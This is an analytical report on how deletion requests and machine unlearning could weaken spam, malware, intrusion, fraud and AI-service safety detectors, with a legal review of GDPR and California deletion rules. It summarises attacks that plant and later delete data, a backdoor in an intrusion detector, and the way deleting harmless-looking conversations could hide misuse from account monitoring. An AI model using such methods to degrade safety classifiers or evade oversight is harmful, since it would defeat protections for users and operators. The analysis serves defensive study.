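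A few experiments have measured what happens when spam, moderation, malware and intrusion models lose training data. The most useful figure is recall, the share of bad cases a detector catches. When bad cases are rare, recall can fall sharply while overall accuracy barely changes.

### Spam and toxic comments

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, asked how many examples of an unwanted kind an organisation must delete before a model trained on the rest stops recognising that kind. Their concerns were privacy and copyright, but the question would also matter to a spammer who wanted a filter to stop recognising spam.

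They tested one filter for spam text messages and another for toxic comments, both based on word frequencies. They deleted a growing share of the bad messages and retrained each time. For the toxic comment filter, they deleted only comments containing any of five common swear words, and these comments made up 8.6% of the training set. The most effective method was to delete messages that resembled the average bad message and differed from the average of the rest.

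| Filter | Recall fell to | Share deleted, chosen | Share deleted, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments with swear words | About 0.7 | 80% | 95% |
| Spam text messages | 0.60 | 70% | 90% |

Recall on the comments with swear words started at about 0.88 and hardly changed until most of those comments had been removed. This is the closest measured counterpart to the hypothetical bank that lost 80% of its examples of one fraud scheme. In the measured case, the loss lowered recall by nearly 20 percentage points.

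Few groups of requesters could cause losses on this scale. A ring would need to own 70% of the spam in the training set and know roughly what typical spam and legitimate messages look like. Spam messages reuse the same words, so a filter can learn what to look for from even a small remainder. This redundancy probably explains why the filters held up so well.

If a ring did succeed, the operator might be slow to notice. As deletions removed spam from the training set, the filter's accuracy on legitimate messages rose slightly, because it flagged fewer messages and so raised fewer false alarms.

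### Ransomware

Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection*, trained a detector on records of how 2,000 Windows programs behave. Half of the programs were ransomware, from 30 families. The researchers used SISA, the sharding method, and deleted examples in up to ten rounds as a stress test. No attacker chose which examples to delete.

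The table shows the change in F1 score when deletions fell across all the shards. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1.

| Share of training data deleted | 5 shards | 10 shards | 20 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| 10% | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| 50% | 0.959 | 0.942 | 0.933 |
| About 97% | 0.904 | 0.185 | 0 |

The test in the last row appears to have deleted all but 50 of the 1,600 examples in each training set. The paper puts the number deleted at about 160, but it also describes ten rounds at 10%, which add up to nearly the whole set, and the error rates it reports for the deleted and remaining examples fit a remainder of only 50. Split among 20 shards, that leaves two or three examples in each. The system drops any shard with fewer than ten, so it had no models left to vote.

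The collapse is therefore weak evidence about realistic deletion requests. The third row is more informative. Losing half the training data lowered the score by only about two points, and some of that drop may come from shorter retraining rather than the lost data. Ferdous and colleagues retrained each affected shard for 2,000 steps, compared with 5,000 in the original training.

The detector scored 0.993 without shards, so splitting the data into 20 shards lowered the score more than deleting half of the data did. When all the deletions fell in one shard, the score changed by less than 0.01 because the other shards outvoted the weakened one.

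### Network intrusion

Magalhães and colleagues used two collections of network traffic. IoT-23 comes from infected and clean smart devices, and GeNIS comes from simulated attacks on a company network. They deleted 0.01% of the training data (about 69 records from IoT-23 and 224 from GeNIS) and retrained XGBoost, a decision-tree model, from scratch.

On IoT-23, recall went from 98.17% to 98.18% after the deletions, and the GeNIS results also barely changed. However, the reported recall matches the overall accuracy to six decimal places, which suggests that it averages over attacks and normal traffic, so it may not show how many attacks the model missed. The deletions were also far too few to test what a coordinated group could do.

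The retraining times may matter more. Full retraining took about five seconds on IoT-23 and about four on GeNIS, which has 2.2 million training records. An operator who can retrain a model this quickly has little reason to use approximate unlearning, which the attacks that use altered data depend on.

Magalhães and colleagues also planted a backdoor in IoT-23 to check whether unlearning removed it. They set three inputs to fixed values in the records due for deletion and gave all those records the same label. The trained model then gave that label to more than 99.9% of test records with the same three values. Retraining without the planted records cut this to 6%.

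So a backdoor in a security model can require very little data, far less than most of the image attacks planted. But this experiment deleted the poison itself. A masked attack would delete the data that hides the backdoor, and nobody has shown that this backdoor can be hidden that way. The researchers also wrote the values directly into the dataset, while an outsider would have to generate traffic that produced them.

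With five shards, the backdoor worked only 7% to 8% of the time even before unlearning. That figure overstates how well sharding protects a model, because the researchers put every planted record in one shard, where the other four could outvote it. An attacker's records would normally be spread across all five.

### Detectors that learn from connections

Some fraud detectors use a graph neural network, which scores each payment or account using its own details and those of the payments or accounts linked to it. Deleting one account also removes its links, so the detector loses information about accounts that nobody asked to delete. In the refund example, erasing account B had a similar effect on a simple rule.

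*Inductive Graph Unlearning* (2023) used the Elliptic dataset, a graph of more than 200,000 Bitcoin transactions. About 2% are labeled illicit, for activities such as scams and ransomware, 21% are labeled legitimate, and the rest are unlabeled. The detector was trained on the first 30 of 49 two-week periods and tested on the last 15.

To make deletion faster, the researchers split each period's graph into 20 parts and trained a model on each. Splitting cuts many of the links the detector relies on, so their method filled the gaps with artificial neighbours. In the first eight test periods, this method performed almost as well as a model trained on the whole graph. Earlier splitting methods did clearly worse, and in one period their F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was more than 10% lower. In the last seven periods, there were too few illicit transactions to distinguish the methods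 by this score.

The detector was weaker before anyone sent a deletion request, so the loss in performance came from preparing for deletion. These results don't show how recall changes as illicit transactions disappear from the training data.

*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack on graph models and names financial platforms as one place where companies use them. The attacker adds fake accounts to the graph, waits for the model's owner to train on them, and then requests their deletion. The accounts do no harm during training, but removing them through approximate unlearning greatly reduces the model's accuracy on benchmark graphs.

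Two of the paper's assumptions fit a bank poorly. The first is that the attacker has the entire training graph, whereas a bank's payment graph is private. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because outsiders can collect data from social networks and public cryptocurrency ledgers. The second is that the attacker can choose the labels of the invented accounts, whereas a bank labels accounts itself. The paper also assumes that the owner can't refuse a deletion request, despite the legal exemptions.

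### Attacks that researchers have only assumed

Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, propose a faster form of approximate unlearning for uses such as spam filters and intrusion detection. Methods of this type estimate the effect of retraining from the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Repeating that calculation for every deletion is slow. The new method does it once, for an example $z$, and reuses the result for a similar example $x$:

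$$w_x = w_z + \frac{\alpha + 1}{1 - s_z}\,(w_z - w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the original weights, $w_z$ for the weights after unlearning $z$, and $w_x$ for the weights after unlearning both. The correlation between the two examples' inputs is $\alpha$, and $s_z$ measures how strongly $z$ influenced the model. On housing data, the shortcut took about 2 milliseconds per example instead of 170.

The second update always moves the weights in the same direction as the first, and $x$ affects only the distance. When $s_z$ is close to zero, the second update is twice as large as the first if the two examples are perfectly correlated, and as large as the first if they are uncorrelated, which is why the method needs a minimum similarity to be safe. A requester who could shape the inputs might be able to exploit this.

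In their threat model, Thakur and colleagues describe an attacker who has access to the model and tries to cause errors by requesting the removal of harmless data. They assume that this attacker can't craft inputs to produce a high correlation. They also assume a threat to network security, but they don't simulate the attack and leave tests against attackers to future work. Their own tests use house prices, diabetes records, handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects, faces and artificial data.

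Errors built up even without an attacker. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the remaining data was 88% after a batch of five deletions and 77% after a batch of 50. On CIFAR-10, the same increase in batch size changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Claims about finance also go beyond the evidence. Brodzinski (2024), in *Survey of Security and Data Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, warns that repeated deletion requests could degrade a bank's fraud detection and cause losses, but gives only hypothetical examples. None of the experiments described here measured how many frauds a payment fraud model missed after an attacker chose which training data to delete.

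One apparent exception concerns a different attack. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) discusses "machine unlearning attacks" on intrusion detectors for power grids, a term from earlier work by Paphitis and colleagues. In these attacks, someone with access to the training data changes the labels on one type of intrusion, and once the operator retrains the detector, it stops recognising that type. Paphitis and colleagues found that changing 10% to 20% of the labels greatly reduced detection of the targeted type but hardly changed overall accuracy.

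Deletion appears to do less harm than relabelling here, as it did in the image experiments. Deleting 20% of the targeted toxic comments had almost no effect on recall, although the datasets are too different for an exact comparison.

### Three layers of defence in an AI service

AI companies' defences against misuse include safety classifiers, refusals trained into the model, and monitoring of accounts over time for patterns that don't appear in any single conversation. These defences depend on different data.

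| Layer | Data it depends on | What a user's deletion request could remove | When the effect would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | Labelled examples, often synthetic | Real conversations in the training set | After the next training run |
| Refusals trained into the model | Example prompts and answers, mostly from models and paid workers | Any user conversations in the training set | In a later model, or sooner if the company unlearns on request |
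| Account monitoring | Past conversations, flags, bans and links between accounts | Any of this that the company has no ground to keep | As soon as the company erases it |

The risk to a classifier depends on who wrote its training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used a language model to generate training examples from it. Contractors supplied additional harmless queries to reduce false alarms. A Claude user who asks Anthropic to delete their data can't remove examples that a model or a contractor wrote.

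OpenAI used more real data in an earlier classifier. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues combined public and synthetic data with messages from the company's live service. They searched the live traffic for examples of rare categories, which random sampling would mostly miss.

Deletion requests could remove training data from a classifier built this way, and the rare categories would be the most exposed. If a few users supplied most of the real examples of one kind of misuse, they could remove a large share of them, as with the rare fraud scheme. Synthetic examples would limit the damage if they covered the same kind of misuse. The spam and toxic-comment results also suggest that a classifier can lose most of its examples before recall falls sharply, although neither experiment used prompts to an AI model.

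Refusals also depend largely on data that users did not write. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A language model wrote 77% of the prompts and people wrote the rest. Another model, guided by written principles, judged which answers were less harmful. Companies also train on some users' conversations, so user data may influence refusals somewhat, but each person's share of that data is tiny.

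The greater risk to refusals comes from accepting unlearning requests without adequate checks. Song, Kim and colleagues found in *Refusal Is Not an Option* that doing so weakened refusals in the models they tested. The usual practice of leaving existing models unchanged avoids this risk.

Account monitoring is the most exposed layer because it relies on past conversations. A person might spread a harmful project over weeks of questions that each look innocent. A classifier that sees one question at a time may flag none of them, while an investigator who reads them together could recognise the project. If the person deletes each conversation soon after it ends, the investigator has much less to read.

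Retention rules reduce this exposure, mainly for conversations that a classifier has already flagged. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic normally removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. If its classifiers had flagged a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, it could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. OpenAI's terms that year also normally required deleted ChatGPT conversations to be removed within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Companies revise these terms often, so the periods may have changed.

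Such rules make account monitoring depend on the message classifier. The company can keep evidence for investigating an account if the classifier catches even one message, but otherwise the account's history may be deleted on the normal schedule. Deletion therefore does most to hide misuse in which each message looks harmless on its own, which is the kind that account monitoring is meant to find.

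Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company stores no prompts or answers after processing them. In 2025, OpenAI stored businesses' API content for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers could have theirs excluded. Anthropic offered similar contracts but still kept the results of its safety classifiers.

A zero-retention contract leaves a larger gap in the history than a deletion request does. The text is gone before anyone can investigate it, so the company must rely on checks made while the model answers and on any classifier results it keeps. However, a consumer can delete a conversation without explaining why, while a zero-retention customer needs the company's approval, which gives the company a chance to find out who they are and what they plan to do.

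## European law on keeping data for fraud and security

An AI company that keeps a flagged conversation after the user deletes it, or a bank that keeps a record of a forged passport, must be able to justify this under the GDPR. The GDPR has no general security exception to the right to erasure. A controller that wants to keep such data first checks whether the person has a ground for erasure. If the ground is an objection, the controller weighs its reasons against the person's interests. If a valid ground remains, the controller needs one of a short list of exceptions.

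### Grounds for erasure

In its 2026 review of erasure, the EDPB lists the six grounds in Article 17(1):

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue, or the objection is to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
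- a law requires the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data from a child, with consent, for an online service.

If none of these applies, the controller can refuse the request without relying on any exception. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the controller decided before the request arrived, especially its purpose and legal basis for collecting the data.

Suppose a shop collects an address only to deliver a parcel. Once the parcel has arrived and the return period has passed, the shop no longer needs the address and must erase it on request. If the shop had also told customers it would keep addresses for a year to detect refund abuse, it could argue that it still needs this one. Its case would be much weaker if it first thought of that purpose when the request arrived. The Finnish data protection authority fined a parking enforcement company €75,000,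 partly because the company kept data it no longer needed. A court later reduced the fine to €70,000.

Consent is a poor legal basis for fraud detection because a fraudster can withdraw it. Controllers usually rely on legitimate interests instead. Article 6 of the GDPR lets them process data they need for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests outweigh it. Recital 47 gives the example of processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. Recital 49 gives the example of processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security, such as stopping unauthorised access and malicious code. Recitals guide the interpretation of the GDPR but create no separate rules.

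These recitals help a controller justify having the data in the first place. They don't add fraud prevention or security to the exceptions in Article 17, so the controller still has to address any objection.

### When the person objects

Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons connected with their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A bank has to explain why it needs this person's record, not just that fraud is a serious problem.

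In the two Swedish decisions described earlier, the media company could keep its payment identifiers, but Boozt had to stop using a shopper's data to block her. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a controller is more likely to succeed if it keeps a minimal identifier and tells people about it in advance.

Even an objection that eventually fails can temporarily weaken a detector. Under Article 18, a person who has objected can demand that the controller restrict the data while it decides whose interests prevail. The controller may store restricted data but use it only for a few purposes, including legal claims and protecting another person's rights. The EDPB also suggests restricting data when a controller needs time to analyse an erasure request.

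A detector that looks up a restricted record is using it. If the marketplace moves the banned seller's record out of its live system during the review, the seller can register again. The marketplace could argue that checking new accounts against the record protects buyers whom the seller might defraud. It would need to decide whether to rely on this argument before the first objection arrives, because staff who restrict data automatically would allow the seller to register again.

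The EDPB criticises controllers that lawfully refuse to erase data but then fail to limit access to it, for example by separating it from other systems. A fraud team can address this criticism by keeping the record where only the detector and a few investigators can access it. Putting the record in an archive that the detector can't search would protect the person's privacy but defeat the purpose of keeping it.

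### Exceptions to erasure

Even if a person has a valid ground, Article 17(3) lets a controller keep data that it needs for certain purposes.

| Exception | Use for fraud or security data |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | Rarely relevant |
| A legal duty or a public task | Covers records that a specific law requires, such as money-laundering records |
| Public health | Not relevant |
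| Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics | Unlikely to cover data used to make decisions about individuals |
| Legal claims | Covers evidence for a concrete dispute |

A controller would struggle to use the exception for statistics to keep a fraud detector's training data. Although a model learns general patterns, Recital 162 describes statistical purposes as ones whose results do not support decisions about particular people, and a fraud detector exists to support such decisions. A university that studies fraud patterns and publishes averages would have a better case.

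A legal duty to keep data is the safest reason to refuse an erasure request, but it covers only the records that the law requires. In two Danish decisions described by Mantelero, companies kept customer accounts active because buyers had two years to complain about faulty goods. The regulator found this unnecessary because customers could complain by email or phone. French decisions allow a controller to move the data it still needs into separate storage after an erasure request, but require it to delete the rest. In Maltese cases about money-laundering and banking law, the regulator expected the controller to tell the person which legal duty prevented erasure.

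A duty to store data does not automatically permit every use of it. A bank that must keep records of a customer's transactions under anti-money-laundering law needs a separate justification for training a card-fraud model on them.

A possible future legal claim is a weaker reason to keep data than an ongoing dispute. Mantelero cites a January 2025 judgment by the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe in Germany. An internet platform had recorded a user's apparent breach of its rules, but it later emerged that hackers had posted the content from her account. The platform wanted to keep the data in case of a future lawsuit, but the court held that an abstract possibility was not enough once the incident was closed.

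Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law limit the right to erasure where this is necessary and proportionate for certain aims, including preventing and detecting crime and protecting other people's rights. A controller can't invoke Article 23 directly, because the restriction has to come from legislation. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, restricts data rights where necessary and proportionate to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Because national laws differ, the same request could succeed in one country and fail in another.

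The UK, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, has a similar restriction. Under Schedule 2 of its Data Protection Act 2018, a controller can refuse erasure to the extent that complying would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Both private companies and the police can use this exemption, but they have to show why erasure would cause that harm in the particular case. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies also do not have to weigh their interest in detecting or preventing crime against the person's interests before processing data they need for that purpose.

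UK banks share fraud reports through Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation that normally keeps each report in its database for six years. People who think a bank has reported them wrongly can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which examines whether the bank had enough evidence to justify the report. A fraudster therefore can't win a complaint merely by asking for privacy.

### The declined applicant

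For example, a payment provider rejects an application because someone has altered the passport photograph. The provider keeps the full application file, including the passport image, address and salary. It also keeps a short fraud record with the applicant's name, date of birth, passport number and the reason for the refusal, so that it can recognise another attempt. The applicant objects and demands that the provider erase everything.

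| Question | Full application file | Short fraud record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider still need it? | Probably not, once the decision is final | Yes, for a limited period |
| Does the provider's interest override the objection? | Doubtful, because the short record does the same job with less data | Probably, if the evidence is good and the provider told applicants about such records |
| Does an exception apply? | Only if a law requires the file or there is a concrete dispute | Same, but the provider may not need one |
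| Likely result | Erase, unless an exception applies | Keep, and explain why |

This supports the advice, described earlier, that a provider may keep minimal information about declined applications. Money-laundering law can require a provider to keep more. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires covered firms to keep identity documents for five years, and that period can start when a firm refuses a customer. A covered provider would have to refuse requests to erase those documents.

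The result also changes if the applicant did nothing suspicious. Malta's data protection authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of a person who had only asked for a quote, because no law required the insurer to keep it. An applicant whom the provider turned down for low income resembles this person more than the forger. If an identity thief had submitted the altered passport, its real owner could use the same argument as the hacked user in Karlsruhe. The provider would then have to remove the accusation against the owner, though it might still need a warning that someone had misused their identity.

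The provider would find it harder to justify keeping the application as a training example than keeping the short fraud record, which helps it recognise this particular applicant. A training example helps a model recognise forgeries in general, and losing one out of thousands would rarely make a difference. The provider would therefore struggle to show that this example is strictly necessary, even if losing fifty similar ones would do serious damage.

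That difficulty favours coordinated requesters, because controllers normally assess each person's request separately. A provider could argue that it must consider the effect of accepting every similar request, but Mantelero's digest describes no decision on this argument. The provider could also anonymise the example, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Several authorities told the EDPB that controllers who tried this often did too little for it to count as erasure, for example by masking only part of the data.

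### How controllers use the exceptions

In the EDPB's survey of controllers, described earlier, more than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions. Some controllers refused requests by citing legitimate interests but didn't weigh them against the person's interests, or didn't record how they had. Others couldn't say how many requests they had refused. One controller kept all its data for its longest retention period, which was meant for only one kind of processing.

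However, authorities that carried out enforcement investigations found that the refusals they saw were generally justified. One reported that the controller was entitled to keep the data in most of the complaints it received. The problem may therefore more often be poor reasoning and record-keeping than wrong decisions.

The review contains little about fraud teams. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten replied. More than half of the replies came from public bodies.

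A controller might still delete fraud records because it fears a penalty for refusing a deletion request. The maximum fine for violating people's data rights is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Mantelero finds that regulators usually resolve cross-border erasure cases through a settlement or a reprimand. They mostly impose fines when a controller has also broken many other rules. A controller that documents a reasonable decision to keep a minimal fraud record has little reason to expect a large fine, even if the regulator disagrees.

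### Requests made in bad faith

Article 12(5) lets a controller refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The controller must prove that the request meets this standard. The rule applies to several data rights, including erasure, and gives repetitive requests as an example of excessive ones.

The leading case is about the right of access, which lets people see their own data. A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The company refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He said his request was genuine and demanded at least €1,000.

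On 19 March 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that even a first request can be excessive. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) from the CJEU, the controller must show that the person did not want to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful, but intended to create the conditions for a compensation claim. Relevant circumstances include:

- whether the person had to provide the data;
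- why they provided it;
- how much time passed before the request;
- how the person behaved.

Public information about many similar requests to other companies can also help prove intent. The court left it to the German court to decide whether this man had acted abusively.

The ruling does not address erasure. Because Article 12(5) covers both rights, a controller could reasonably argue that a first deletion request can also be abusive, but no decision described here confirms this inference. The argument would apply better to some attacks than to others.

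Someone who plants data in order to delete it later would most closely resemble the newsletter subscriber. They provide data voluntarily, already planning the later request, and may do so through many accounts. The controller would still have to prove the plan. A masked attack looks like ordinary contributions followed by an ordinary request, and the attacker can wait months between the two.

The banned seller is a harder case. The seller provided data to sell goods and now wants the marketplace to stop holding it, which is exactly what the right to erasure offers. Wanting to escape a ban is a bad motive, but many people have mixed motives for deletion. A person might want to delete an embarrassing conversation both for privacy and to avoid trouble at work. The marketplace would usually do better to show that it still needs the ban record than to prove what the seller intends.

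Coordinated requests are also difficult to refuse as repetitive if each person makes only one. Evidence that the same group organised them could help justify a refusal, but some members might still have ordinary reasons for deletion.

A controller that refuses a request as abusive may still have to erase the data. Mantelero explains that controllers have a separate duty to erase data when a ground in Article 17 applies, whether or not anyone asks. If the marketplace no longer needed the seller's record, it would have to delete the record even after rejecting the request. Article 12(5) therefore helps controllers most against disruptive or deceptive requests, and least when they have no other reason to keep the data.

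### When the trained model is personal data

The right to erasure can apply to a trained model if the model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should assess each model individually.

Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A controller can support its case by testing the model against known attacks, including attempts to reconstruct training data or to find out whether it included a particular person's data.

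A detector's form affects whether it can be defended as anonymous. A nearest-neighbour detector can contain people's data in plain form. A small fraud model that takes a few numbers and returns only a score would be easier to defend, although the controller would still need evidence. A safety classifier built on a large language model might memorise parts of the conversations used to train it, especially if it can produce text.

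If the model is anonymous, the controller has to consider erasing the training examples but doesn't have to make the model unlearn them. Attacks that rely on approximate unlearning are then not possible unless the controller uses it for another reason. Tests showing that a model does not leak personal data can therefore also protect a detector against hostile deletion requests.

If the model is not anonymous, the controller must also apply the same grounds and exceptions to its weights. If none lets it keep the data, it may need to retrain the model or use unlearning. The opinion mentions unlearning as one possible response when people report that a model has memorised their data. It does not require any particular technique, so a controller that can afford full retraining can avoid the risks of a cheaper update.

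The EDPB's opinion also lists an AI system for detecting fraudulent content or behaviour, and better detection of threats to an information system, as examples of possible legitimate interests. The developer must still show that it needs the personal data and that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

Depending on the circumstances, an authority can order a developer that trained its model unlawfully to erase the whole training set or the model itself. A fraud team that collected data without a valid legal basis could therefore lose its detector even without an attacker.

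### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws, could change some of these rules. The European Commission set it out on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations over the final text can begin once the European Parliament adopts its position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

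The package includes a rule on abusive requests, but controllers can't yet count on it to help them refuse hostile deletion requests. In the Commission's draft, the new wording on abuse covers only access requests. The draft would also make it easier to prove that a request is excessive, because a controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe it is. That change is not expressly limited to access requests. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the member states' version as making it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but notes that it is unclear from their press release how far this would go.

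Other proposed changes could affect detectors more directly. The member states want the GDPR to confirm that developers can train and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, as many already do. People could also object to any AI processing of their data, including processing based on a contract or a legal duty, which they generally can't object to now. This could give a requester a new way to challenge some AI detectors, although a legal duty to keep records would still be a reason to refuse erasure.

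The member states' text also covers sensitive information, such as health data, that ends up in training data unintentionally. A company that finds such data would have to remove it or, if that were technically impossible, stop it from appearing in the system's output or reaching third parties. For this kind of data, the law would accept an alternative when unlearning doesn't work.

Under the member states' position, pseudonymised (coded) data would also no longer count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind the codes. This might let a shared fraud database keep coded records after a merchant deletes its own copy. But the exclusion would not apply to a company that processes the data on a merchant's behalf, and the data would become personal again if the database passed it to someone who could identify the people. Either exception could easily apply to a database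 that helps merchants recognise returning fraudsters.

Supporters present the reform as a way to reduce costs without weakening privacy. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), White quotes Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee said it would maintain high standards for privacy and citizens' rights.

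Digital-rights groups disagree. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls the member states' position "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, welcomed an earlier compromise that dropped some of the Commission's proposals, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still argues that lawmakers should reject the whole package.

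*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their employment rights. A broad rule against using data rights for purposes other than data protection could stop some fraudsters, but it could also block workers like these.

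## California's deletion law and its security exemption

Unlike the GDPR, California's deletion law has an express exemption for security. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets a business refuse to delete personal information it reasonably needs for any of eight purposes in section 1798.105(d) of the state's Civil Code. Tobin (2026) lists all eight in *The Fine Print*, a series of articles for the privacy app Sirveil. One purpose is "security and integrity", and the others include finishing a transaction, debugging and complying with a legal obligation.

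### What counts as security and integrity

The software vendor ProteusCyber reproduces the CCPA's definition, which covers the ability:

- of a network or information system to detect incidents that compromise personal information;
- to detect security incidents, resist conduct that is malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal, and help bring those responsible to court;
- of a business to keep people physically safe.

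The marketplace that banned a seller for shipping nothing could use the second part to keep the ban and the note linking the seller's account to two others. An AI company could use the second or third part to keep a conversation in which a user sought help building a weapon. The conduct doesn't have to be a crime, because malicious and deceptive acts also count. But if a retailer in Boozt's position had a shopper who complained unusually often about quality, it would probably still have to show that she was deceiving it.

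The business must also reasonably need to keep the information to help ensure security and integrity, and its use must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to that purpose. It does not have to weigh its reasons against the person's interests, as a European controller often must after an objection. As in Europe, a short fraud record on the applicant with the altered passport would meet these requirements more easily than the full application file.

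A business can justify keeping training examples more easily under California law than under European law, because the data only has to "help" ensure security. But the California statute doesn't say whether the business can consider the combined effect of many similar deletion requests.

Tobin quotes a state regulation that requires a business refusing a deletion request to give "a detailed explanation of the basis for the denial", including any exemption, unless the law prohibits giving one. A fraudster who receives such an explanation learns that the business suspects them.

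Many detectors use data that the CCPA does not cover, so their operators don't need the exemption to refuse a deletion request. The law excludes information covered by federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting, including much of what a bank knows about its customers. It also exempts many small businesses. According to *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for state lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a business is covered only if it has more than $25 million in annual revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. A small Californian shop can therefore often ignore a deletion request that a small European shop would have to answer.

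### One request to every data broker

In 2023, California passed the Delete Act, which created a separate deletion system for data brokers, businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. People submit requests through a shared platform called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). A DROP request does not apply to a marketplace, bank or AI company that the person deals with directly, so the banned seller would still have to write to the marketplace.

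The state's privacy regulator runs the platform. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Processing DROP requests* describes what brokers have had to do since 1 August 2026:

1. A California resident submits one free request with identifying details such as a name, date of birth, email address and phone number. It goes to every registered broker except any that the person excludes.
2. Each broker downloads lists of these details at least once every 45 days. The lists give the details only as hashed codes.
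3. The broker converts its own records to the same format, hashes them and looks for matches.
4. If it finds one, it deletes all the person's information that is not exempt, including its guesses about them, and tells its contractors to do the same.
5. It reports the result to the agency within 45 days of receiving the request.
6. It keeps a suppression list, a minimal record of who has asked for deletion, and checks new data against it before selling that data.

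The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Text of Regulations* gives brokers four codes for reporting the result.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Record deleted | The broker found the person and deleted their non-exempt data |
| Record opted out of sale | The details matched several people, so the broker kept the data but stopped selling it |
| Record exempted | The broker found the person and kept everything under an exemption |
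| Record not found | The broker found no match |

The second code means that one person's request can affect others. If four people in a broker's files share a phone number and one of them submits it, the broker must stop selling data about all four, unless an exemption applies.

A broker that fails to delete faces a fine of $200 per request per day. The law firm Fenwick's *Don't DROP the Ball on Upcoming Changes to the California Delete Act* calculates that 50,000 unprocessed requests could lead to fines of $10 million a day. The fines apply whether or not the broker has registered.

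Use of the platform has grown quickly. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) counted more than 300,000 users and over 500 registered brokers at the end of July. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, reported more than 600 brokers by the end of September. On 24 November the agency announced over 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. That comes to more than 120 million deletions, but Tobin points out that the agency did not explain in the announcement how it counts a deletion. The figures also depend on brokers' self-reporting.

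### What identity checks could lose

Banks, lenders and online shops buy data from brokers to check whether applicants are who they claim to be. A check might compare the name, address and phone number on an application with records collected over many years. If the broker has deleted those records, the check finds nothing, and an honest applicant may have to send more documents. Deletion could also help fraudsters who invent identities. Invented people have no history, and a missing history becomes a less useful warning sign as more real people lack records.

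The average effect should be small so far, since 600,000 people are about 1.5% of California's population. But fraudsters may be more likely than others to use the platform, and nobody outside the brokers can see whether they are.

The law also shields much of this data from deletion requests. The next table shows how the law applies to a hypothetical broker that sells data to both advertisers and fraud teams.

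| What the broker holds about a person | After a DROP request |
|---|---|
| Guesses about income and shopping interests | Must delete |
| Past addresses, sold only to advertisers | Must delete |
| Past addresses, sold for identity checks | Can probably keep, if reasonably necessary |
| Credit reports covered by federal law | Not covered by the Delete Act |
| Property records from a government office | Not covered, because they are public |
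| Hashed details on the suppression list | Must keep |

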